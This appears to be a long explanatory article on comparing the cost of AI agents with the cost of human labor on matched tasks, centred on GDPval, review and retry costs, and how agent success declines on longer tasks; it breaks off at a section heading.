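# The cost of AI versus human labor on the same tasks, as a measure of substitution

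## What the cost ratio measures and how it is put together

The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a deliverable divided by a person's cost for the same deliverable. If a translator charges $100 for a document and a model produces an equally good translation for $5, the ratio is 0.05. A ratio below 1 means the AI is cheaper. Some studies divide the person's cost by the AI's instead, so they would report a ratio of 20 for this example and call the model "20 times cheaper."

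Since 2025, researchers at AI companies, universities and evaluation groups have calculated such ratios for office documents, software, freelance projects and research problems. The ratios interest employers and people who study where AI is heading, because a falling ratio might show machines taking over people's work sooner than statistics on jobs and pay do. But the ratio depends heavily on how costs are counted, and two careful accountants could give figures a hundred times apart for the same work.

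The comparison needs a matched task, in which a person and an AI work from the same brief and their results are judged by the same standard. If the standard differs, a cheap bad report can count as equal to an expensive good one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on office work, comes close to this ideal. Experts compared unlabeled human and AI deliverables made from the same request. The acceptance rate is the share of AI deliverables that such judges rate at least as good as the human's. Other studies match tasks more loosely. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 94 tasks from companies that use AI agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps, using tools. An AI system estimated what each task would cost in human labor and domain experts corrected the estimate, so the human cost is based on estimated hours.

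### The AI's side

The lowest estimate of the AI's cost is the inference cost of one attempt, meaning the price of running the model. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word, at prices that vary by type of token. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of agents on video post-production, applies list prices to five types: fresh input, input the provider stored at an earlier step, input being stored for later steps, visible output, and the model's reasoning, which it prices like output. Patwardhan and colleagues instead took the average invoiced cost of three attempts at each task. The two methods would give different results for a customer with a discount.

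An organization that runs an open model on its own or rented machines doesn't pay per token. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, reran the public GDPval tasks this way and calculated the cost of each run, including losing and timed-out runs, from published prices for the processors and memory it used. For GLM 5.2, which produced the most value of the five models they tested, the difference between gross and net value implies a running cost of about $1.92 a task.

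Using an agent in an office involves other costs. Somebody has to write the brief, collect the files and set up the scaffold (the software around the model). The agent may call paid tools, and a person has to find out which attempts failed. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) therefore separates the resource cost of executing a task from the return that remains after human oversight. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a setup with cheaper runs can raise total spending if it causes more rework.

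A raw cost ratio counts only the computing bill for one attempt, whether or not the result is usable. The cost per accepted result counts everything an employer spends to get one usable deliverable, including failed attempts, human repair and review. The review cost is the cost of the human time needed to judge whether the AI's work is usable.

### The person's side

The denominator, the human cost, is usually calculated as hours worked times an hourly wage. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how long each task had taken, had other reviewers check the answers, and multiplied the times by the median wage for the occupation. The average task took 404 minutes and cost $361. The experts had 14 years' experience on average, so the median wage probably understates what they would charge, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. A higher wage would lower the ratio.

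That wage also leaves out most of what an employer pays on top of it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers in the United States paid $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and the rest benefits. Benefits therefore add about 43 percent to the wage, compared with the 30 percent that Lu and colleagues add. Their 94 tasks come to 2,420 hours and $154,000 to $231,000, or roughly $64 to $95 an hour.

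A study can use actual fees instead of assumed rates. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two versions of an open-source agent cost $0.94 and $2.39, for raw cost ratios of 0.04 and 0.10. These ratios cover all the tasks in the study, including those where the agent's work was unacceptable. The paper adds that people may still have to verify what agents produce.

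The ratio also depends on which workers the AI is compared with. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test on office software, records both working time and an estimated market price for each task. Its human time is the average of the two fastest valid completions by people with basic office skills, working without AI. Using the fastest completions lowers the human cost and so raises the ratio. Zeinali and colleagues found that experts with AI assistance needed about 23 percent less time than experts without it, and that GLM 5.2 equaled the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it equaled the unassisted experts' work. As workers adopt AI, their labor becomes cheaper and their work harder to match, so an unchanged agent looks worse by comparison.

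### One job, several ratios

Suppose a company wants a ten-page market report. An analyst takes ten hours at $60 an hour, so the human cost is $600. An agent drafts the report for $6 in computing. The raw cost ratio is 0.01.

Using the agent also takes staff time. A colleague on the same pay spends 45 minutes preparing the files and instructions ($45), and checking each draft takes two hours ($120). If the first draft has errors and the second passes, the two attempts and two checks cost $252. Preparation brings the total to $297, and the ratio is now about 0.5. If the second draft also fails and the analyst writes the report from scratch, the company has spent $897 on a $600 job.

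| What the comparison counts | AI side | Human side | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill for one draft | $6 | $600 | 0.01 |
| Preparation, two drafts, two checks; second draft accepted | $297 | $600 | 0.5 |
| The same, but both drafts rejected and the analyst does the job | $897 | $600 | 1.5 |
| Second draft accepted, against a freelancer who charges $250 | $297 | $250 | 1.2 |

The third row shows a single report that went badly by chance. A company ordering hundreds of reports would care about the average, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs. The agent succeeds on its second try in both the second and last rows, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.2 only because the human competitor in the last row is cheaper. If the first draft had passed, the AI's side would have cost $171 and the ratio against the freelancer would have been about 0.7.

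Including benefits at the American average raises the analyst's cost to $857 and lowers the raw ratio to 0.007. But the colleague who prepares and checks also gets benefits, and including those keeps the second row at about 0.49, because human time already makes up most of the cost on the AI's side. For the same reason, free computing would only lower that row from 0.50 to 0.475.

### Price and quantity

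The cost ratio is a relative price, like the price of gas heating against electric heating. Substitution is a change in quantities, such as analysts spending fewer hours on market reports because AI agents now write them. Economists link the two through the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the mix of inputs that follows a one percent change in their relative price. If the elasticity is zero, the mix of human and machine work stays the same even if the agent becomes ten times cheaper. If it is well above 1, a fall in the agent's price shifts both work and spending toward the machine.

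That number can't be measured from matched tasks, because it depends on what buyers do. It is also hard to get elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve American economic series for signs of an AI-driven transformation, but it leaves out the substitutability of capital for labor because timely and consistent estimates are "difficult to maintain and interpret."

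Risk is one reason why buyers may ignore a low price. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a condition under which moving a task from a person to an AI lowers an organization's total cost:

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(human) + λR(human)

Here C is the cost of doing the task, R is its risk, and λ is the weight the organization puts on risk. In the market report example, let R be the expected loss in dollars and λ be 1. If a serious error that gets past the checker costs the company $100,000, and this happens once in 200 reports with the agent and once in 1,000 with the analyst, the expected losses are $500 and $100. Adding these to the task costs gives $797 for the agent and $700 for the analyst, so the analyst keeps the job even though the cost ratio is 0.5.

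Price can also be a misleading measure of substitution. A company that needs a report by morning might pay more for the agent than for an analyst. Cheap reports might attract buyers who would never have paid $600 for one, so machine output would grow without reducing analysts' hours. A low ratio makes substitution possible, but only records of hours, hiring, orders or pay can show whether it has happened.

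### Takeoff and early warning

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress and its economic effects speed up sharply. In one version, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes this loop and cites a March 2025 estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. Another version concerns the whole economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which first called its tracker the Takeoff Tracker, used the term to mean explosive growth in which production shifts to capital, including AI, and human labor becomes a smaller share of inputs.

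The choice of version matters because each makes a different set of tasks worth pricing. Cheap market reports would be relevant to economy-wide growth but have little to do with the research loop, where the relevant price is that of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly lists the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI has substantially automated as evidence on "the takeoff crux."

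A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict. Building permits, for example, lead construction jobs because builders file for permits before they hire. The question is whether the cost ratio could give earlier warning of takeoff than official wage figures, which arrive late.

How late pay figures arrive depends on the source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published American pay by occupation for May 2025 in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) on 15 May 2026, after a lapse in federal funding delayed the release. Those estimates pool six rounds of a survey going back to November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The Bureau adjusts the older answers to the present, but a sudden drop in one occupation's pay would probably still show up slowly. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, including the freelancers whose fees some cost ratios use.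 Broader figures come out sooner. The Bureau published its index of employers' pay and benefit costs for June 2026 on 31 July, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses monthly updates from the payroll company ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers.

A faster survey could remove part of the delay, but the rest comes from the economy itself, and Patwardhan and colleagues stress this part. They call adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth attributed to AI "lagging indicators," because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread while regulation, culture and procedure changed. They argue that direct tests of what models can do allow an assessment of economic relevance "ahead of widespread adoption." This supports measuring capability early, but the claim that the price of that capability also changes before wages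 do needs separate evidence. For its tracker, the Stanford lab instead chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators."

The ratio is also hard to use for predicting wages, because in a study like GDPval the occupational wage is part of the denominator. If AI did push analysts' pay down, the human cost would fall and the ratio would rise, about a year late and in the wrong direction. Any early warning would have to come from changes in the AI's cost.

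Evidence on the cost of AI versus human labor comes from several kinds of study. GDPval prices office documents, and the Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid for. For software, the evaluation group METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the AI succeeds at it half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord asks what that work costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR (2026) has also proposed an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar than an agent on the same problem. Side-by-side trials and company spending provide evidence beyond the benchmarks, and freelance markets and wage data help show whether people's work and pay have changed.

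## Office tasks set by experts: GDPval

GDPval is a set of 1,320 office tasks that OpenAI collected from working professionals to compare AI deliverables with human ones. Its cost analysis is the source of the claim that GPT-5 can do professional work 474 times more cheaply than a person, which corresponds to a raw AI-to-human cost ratio of about 0.002.

### Choosing and judging the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP, such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. From these they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to five per sector. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each task that the Department of Labor's O*NET database lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted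 by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and concierges, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

Professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with files to work from, and a deliverable that the professional produced. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a page of notes and some screenshots into a branded PDF of instructions for staff on handling reservations for prospective members. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, and OpenAI made five per occupation public, 220 in total. The paper's results come from those.

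An expert in the task's occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. This took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

The experts could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed only 71 percent of the time, so a single verdict is not very reliable, but averaging nearly 2,000 of them removes much of the noise.

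### The price of each side

The human cost in the ratio is the $361 for 404 minutes of work mentioned earlier, or about $54 an hour, which Patwardhan and colleagues consider too low for such experienced people. The experts may also have over- or underestimated their hours. Another table in the paper gives averages of 9.5 hours and $398 for the same 220 tasks, about 40 percent more time and 10 percent more money.

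Errors of this size hardly matter for the raw ratio. If the experts really charged twice the median wage, GPT-5's ratio would fall from 0.0021 to about 0.001, and the model would be extremely cheap either way. Task values vary much more, from $12.59 to $4,114, with a median of $175. Patwardhan and colleagues divide the average human cost by the average AI cost, so a few long projects strongly influence the ratio.

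For AI costs, Patwardhan and colleagues had invoices only for OpenAI's models, which they ran through the company's API, a paid service that lets software send requests to a model. They tested Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' own apps, which handled files better, and they explain that Claude's app doesn't show how many tokens it uses. The study therefore has no cost ratio for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the model that did best in it.

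| Model | Times cheaper than the expert | Raw cost ratio | Bill per task | Time per task | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,172 | 0.0002 | $0.07 | 1.2 minutes | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 1,265 | 0.0008 | $0.29 | 2.2 minutes | 29.1% |
| o3 | 480 | 0.0021 | $0.75 | 2.5 minutes | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 474 | 0.0021 | $0.76 | 4.5 minutes | 39.0% |

The costs and times in the table are $361 and 404 minutes divided by the multiples in the paper. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5 won 35.5 percent of comparisons outright and won or tied 38.8 percent, so the 39.0 percent probably includes ties, which makes it closer to an acceptance rate.

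Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the raw ratio rose about elevenfold while the win rate tripled. The better models cost more per attempt, probably because they do more reasoning. GPT-5 spent more than three times as long on a task as GPT-4o. The computing cost per winning deliverable also rose, from about 56 cents to about $1.95.

The raw ratio of AI cost to human cost rose over these four models while AI's wins in the comparisons tripled, so a falling ratio is a poor warning sign of takeoff. The extra 69 cents is trivial next to $361, and any employer would pay it for a better chance of usable work. Most of the saving also disappears once a person has to check the draft, so the price of computing is a minor part of the decision.

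A user can also pay more to get better work from the same model. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5's win rate by up to 6.1 percentage points and o3's by up to 4.3. Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote a prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its files before submitting them, which eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. They also had GPT-5 produce four versions and a second copy of the model pick the best. The new prompt and scaffold together raised the win rate by about 5 points. Four versions cost roughly four times as much as one, so the raw ratio would still be only about 0.008.

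OpenAI's headline figure was more conservative than its table. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, the company described the models as about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, counting only inference time and API costs, which gives an AI-to-human cost ratio of about 0.01.

### Acceptance rates since 2025

In the original study, expert graders rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables at least as good as the human expert's. The strongest models nearly matched the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. When graders preferred the expert's deliverable to GPT-5's, they most often still called GPT-5's acceptable.

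Scores rose quickly after that. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1 percent for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. The Pro score was still the highest in February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham thought Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 might do better in an official test, because it had clearly beaten GPT-5.2 in an outside version of the benchmark.

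The 70.9 percent acceptance rate includes ties. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's work to the human's in 49.8 percent of comparisons, called 21.1 percent a tie and preferred the human's in 29.1 percent. When OpenAI scored the comparison without ties, the model won 61.0 percent. The model was ahead of the experts either way, though by less than the acceptance rate might suggest.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports GDPval scores of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5 but scored slightly lower, at 82.3 percent.

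OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports scores on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, instead of wins and ties against people. In the original GDPval-AA, as Brand and Burnham describe it, an AI judge compared the models' work on the public tasks head to head, with no human work in the comparison. The scores are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so under the usual Elo formula the newer model would win about 81 percent of their comparisons. That suggests continued improvement at office work, but it can't be converted into an acceptance rate.

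Using an AI judge is also a weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, not far below the 71 percent rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

The results OpenAI published for *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 include no GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) found the omission odd. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its president, Greg Brockman, was announcing that the era of such systems had begun. The company may have felt that the test left little room for higher scores, since Brand and Burnham had already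 called it the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed. The 84.9 percent from April appears to be the latest score that compares an OpenAI model with human professionals on GDPval.

### Has anyone updated the cost ratio?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the cost analysis for any later model. The ICLR 2026 version of the GDPval paper has the same four models and the same multiples. The closest thing to an update is OpenAI's one-sentence claim in the GPT-5.2 announcement that the model worked at more than 11 times the speed and less than 1 percent of the cost of an expert, based on "historical metrics."

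Human experts cost $361 a task, so less than 1 percent of that could be anything up to $3.61. GPT-5 cost $0.76, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost could have fallen, or it could have risen almost fivefold. A rise seems more likely, because working 11 times faster than an expert means taking up to 37 minutes a task, and GPT-5 took four and a half.

List prices per token don't establish the cost of a task either. OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's current top model. But OpenAI reports that its newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. At the GPT-6 launch, Brockman told reporters that customers should look at the price per task instead of the price per token.

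The cost comparisons that OpenAI now publishes are mostly between AI models. Newsroom America reported that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at one-twentieth of the cost. These comparisons help buyers choose a model, but they leave out the cost of human labor, so they can't show whether the model is becoming cheaper relative to a person.

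An outside estimate is available for one newer model, GLM 5.2. Figures from Zeinali and colleagues imply a running cost of about $1.92 a task, which would give a ratio of 0.005 against OpenAI's human cost of $361. That is more than twice GPT-5's ratio, but the two ratios count computing costs differently.

### What the tasks leave out

GDPval's requests include nearly all the context a model needs. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter requests, on average 42 percent as long as the originals, that left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

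GPT-5's 76 cents doesn't include the time someone spends writing the longer brief. But experts rated 89 percent of the public tasks as about as clearly specified as real requests, and if a client would write the same brief for a human professional, the cost of writing it applies to both. Leaving it out makes the AI look too cheap only if a person could manage with a shorter brief. That seems likely for an employee who knows the company and can ask a colleague, and less likely for a new freelancer. The experiment tested only GPT-5 on the short requests, so it doesn't show how much worse a human's work would have been with them.

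The models' win rate was also highest on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and it fell steadily as tasks got longer. Because the acceptance rate counts every task equally, whatever it is worth, it probably overstates the share of paid work that the models could do. If an AI succeeds at a $50 task and fails at a $1,000 one, its acceptance rate is 50 percent, but the work it did well makes up less than 5 percent of the total value. The models in that comparison date from 2025, and later scores don't show whether the gap between short and long tasks has closed.

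Brand and Burnham object more broadly that GDPval's tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply job automation. Each task consists of one request and one submission, whereas office workers go back and forth with a client or boss to find out what is wanted and get feedback along the way. GDPval also provides only the files a task requires, so the AI never has to search a crowded shared drive for the right spreadsheet or notice that a colleague's draft is out of date. The tasks leave out the wider business context, such as a company's policies and strategy.

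In APEX-Agents, another benchmark in their review, the company Mercor tries to fix the second problem by adding duplicate files and unrelated, unfinished projects to tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30 percent, compared with 74 percent on GDPval. The added material is only one possible reason for the difference, because Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

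Brand and Burnham also found that over half of GDPval's tasks depend on research on the live web, and that about 5 percent assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still in the future, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened than it was for the original expert. This could have inflated later scores slightly, but it affects too few tasks to explain a rise from 39 to 85 percent.

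They conclude that progress on these benchmarks should go along with real usefulness, but that even near-perfect scores would mean a change in how professionals work, with less time spent producing documents and more spent planning, delegating and checking, as is already true for many programmers. This limits how much substitution a low cost ratio can imply. If an accountant spends two days of a five-day week on work that resembles GDPval tasks, free and flawless AI documents would remove at most 40 percent of the hours in that job. That could still be an enormous change, and an employer with five such accountants might keep only three.

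Nobody knows what that share is for most occupations, and GDPval wasn't designed to measure it. Its public tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or about 14 percent. Five tasks per occupation could hardly cover more. Models that succeed on one kind of report can probably write similar ones, so they can likely do more than 14 percent of the tasks. But O*NET's lists also include work that can't be done by producing a document, such as supervising staff or examining a patient.

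Patwardhan and colleagues concede most of this. They describe GDPval as a limited first version that excludes physical work and any task that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also acknowledge that working out what to do often takes effort in real life and that their requests remove that step. In the conference version, they also warn that others could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement," and say they don't intend the findings to guide decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay.

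## How failures, retries and checking change the price

GPT-5's 76 cents buys a draft that may or may not be usable, and an employer can't tell which without paying somebody to look. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this does to the saving. In their simplest arrangement, a professional runs the model once, reviews the draft, and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. The expected cost per accepted result is then:

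AI bill + review cost + (1 − acceptance rate) × human cost

Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of reviewing a task at $86. Software recorded that experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task the first time they saw it, and the paper prices that time at median wages. GPT-5's acceptance rate was 39 percent, so a professional has to redo the other 61 percent of tasks, which adds an average of $220 per task. With $0.76 for computing, the total is $307 per task, compared with $361 for a professional working without the model. The cost ratio is 0.85, which the paper reports as a 1.18-fold saving. That is about 400 times the ratio based on computing cost alone.

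Grading time is only a stand-in for review time. The graders ranked at least two deliverables, which probably takes longer than checking one. But they weren't accountable for errors, so they may have checked less thoroughly than a professional who has to sign off on the work.

The table shows the same calculation for all four models that Patwardhan and colleagues priced, with their savings multiples in brackets.

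| Model | Acceptance rate | Raw cost ratio | One try, then redo by hand | Retries until a draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 (0.90) | 1.89 (0.53) |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 (1.06) | 0.82 (1.22) |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.0021 | 0.88 (1.13) | 0.68 (1.47) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.0021 | 0.85 (1.18) | 0.61 (1.63) |

GPT-4o has by far the lowest raw ratio, but using it costs more than having the professional do the task alone. The professional has to review every output and still redoes seven tasks out of eight, which brings the average cost to about $402 per task. The ratio after review fell from 1.11 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for GPT-5, while the raw ratio did not fall. Cost per accepted result is therefore a better series to watch for signs of substitution, because it falls when models improve. If GPT-5 had been free, the average cost would have dropped only from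 $307 to $306.

### Break-even and ceiling

A human redoes the task when the model's output is rejected, so trying the model first saves money only if the acceptance rate exceeds (AI bill + review cost) ÷ human cost. For GPT-5, that threshold is $86.76 ÷ $361, or 24 percent. Each percentage point above it saves an average of $3.61 per task.

Even if the AI were free and every draft were perfect, the professional's checking would still cost $86, so the ratio can't fall below 0.24 (a 4.2-fold saving) unless checking gets cheaper.

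OpenAI has not published review-adjusted costs for its later models, but their acceptance rates can go into the 2025 formula. GPT-5.2 Pro's acceptance rate of 74.1 percent gives $180 per accepted result, half the human cost (a ratio of 0.50). GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9 percent gives $141 and a ratio of 0.39. Both calculations keep GPT-5's model cost of 76 cents, which is probably too low, but a cost of $3.61 would raise either ratio by less than 0.01. The assumption that review still costs $86 matters much more.

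On these figures, the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.39 between September 2025 and April 2026. Gaining the remaining 15 points of acceptance would lower it only to 0.24. The ratio would level off even if the models kept improving, because by then most of the cost would be the reviewer's time.

The formula also somewhat understates the cost of using the model, because it uses averages, while models did worst on the longest tasks, which cost the most to redo. If GPT-5's acceptance rate, weighted by task value, were 30 percent, the ratio would be 0.94 instead of 0.85.

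### Trying again

Instead of redoing a rejected task by hand, the professional can ask the model for another draft. If every draft has the same chance of passing, it takes 1 ÷ acceptance rate drafts on average to get a good one, and the expected cost becomes:

(AI bill + review cost) ÷ acceptance rate

For GPT-5 this comes to about $220, or 0.61 times the cost of a person. GPT-4o would need eight drafts and cost nearly twice as much as a person. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer from a language model and treats a human expert as one more way of getting the answer. The cheapest option therefore always has a finite cost, even for a problem that no model can solve.

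Real failures cluster by task, so the retry formula, which treats them as independent, underestimates the cost of retrying. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 78 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Its average success rate is still 39 percent, and allowing one try before a professional takes over still costs $307 a task on average. But retries never finish the impossible tasks, so allowing two tries costs $329 and allowing three costs $368, which is more than having the professional do every task. If failures were independent, two tries would cost $274 and three would cost $254.

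Several researchers have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that the runs all pass or all fail much more often than they would if each run were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. In 83 percent of cases, an AI's runs on a task either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60 percent predicted by a model that treated runs as independent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet passed 19.3 percent of individual runs and passed 13.8 percent of the tasks five times out of five. If its runs had been independent, it would almost never have passed a task all five times.

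Newer models show the same pattern to different degrees. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts, solving 241 tasks every time and 106 never. GPT-6 Astra was even more consistent, solving 231 tasks every time and 147 never. Kimi-K3 succeeded in only 57.4 percent of attempts, but it solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, compared with 79 percent for Claude Opus 5. Retrying helps some models a lot, provided that somebody can afford to check all the attempts.

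Knowing in advance which tasks to give the AI can save more than retrying. In the example where half the tasks are impossible for GPT-5, a professional who gives it only the feasible ones spends $166 on each of those and $361 on each of the others. The average is $264, which lowers the one-try cost ratio from 0.85 to 0.73, a 1.37-fold saving.

Finding out which tasks a model does reliably takes repeated testing. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, and a single run couldn't distinguish the two groups. Choosing tasks based on a few tests also overstates the model's success rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the example of a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task. If a company tests each task ten times and calls it reliable after at least nine successes, 38 percent of the tasks will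 qualify by luck, and their success rate in the tests will be 93 percent.

### Longer tasks

The average GDPval task takes a person less than a working day. Agents fail more often on longer jobs, and how fast their success rate falls determines how far the saving extends to longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for METR's software tasks. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need, its success rate halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount. An agent with a half-life of five hours would complete half of all five-hour tasks and a quarter of ten-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which the agent has to get right.

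The human cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. The cost of one AI attempt grows roughly in proportion too, but the expected number of attempts doubles with every half-life. If one attempt costs a fraction c of the human cost and the task is n half-lives long, the ratio is:

cost ratio = c × 2ⁿ

If computing costs 3 percent as much as the person's time, in line with an estimate for software agents, the ratio reaches 1 at about five half-lives. If reviewing each attempt costs another 24 percent, as in GDPval, c rises to 27 percent and the ratio reaches 1 at just under two half-lives.

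Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, worked through an example in which an agent's chance of success halves with every five hours of task length, a person costs $150 an hour and the agent uses about $18 of computing for each hour of human-equivalent work. The agent's cost is 0.28 times the person's for a one-hour task, 0.50 times for eight hours, 1.37 times for sixteen hours and 40.5 times for a full week. A two-week task would take the agent 65,536 attempts and cost $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person.

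In practice, a person would take over after a failure or two, and the company would lose only the cost of those attempts. The crossing point is still useful because it also marks the task length at which a first attempt stops being worthwhile. Stakenborg estimates that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would lower its ratio from 4.3 to between 1 and 2, including the cost of handovers, although some work doesn't divide cleanly.

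Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that has an extra parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. An agent with k = 0.6 does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the length at which it succeeds half the time, and worse on shorter ones.

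With this curve, the ratio becomes c × 2^(nᵏ), where n is the task's length divided by the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The table compares the two curves, using k = 0.6 for the declining failure rate.

| Task length (n) | Computing only (3%), constant rate | Computing only (3%), declining rate | With review (27%), constant rate | With review (27%), declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
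| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.47 | 276 | 4.3 |

If computing is the only cost, the choice of curve moves the break-even length from 5 to about 15. Once the cost of review is included, the break-even length moves only from 1.9 to 2.9. Under either curve, an agent that needs careful checking is uneconomic on tasks much longer than its 50 percent point.

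The declining rate may also be partly an illusion. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are easier than others, a curve that pools them will show a declining failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no time-horizon curve of the usual kinds can rule out a failure rate that rises during the task. Zhao also analyzed METR's repeated runs, which provide more information. For five frontier models in METR's original data, the results pointed away from a declining rate, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the updated data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

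If the curve bends because tasks differ in difficulty, the declining-rate columns in the table are too optimistic. They use the average chance of success for every retry, but retries are concentrated on the hard tasks, where the chance is lower.

### Errors that get through

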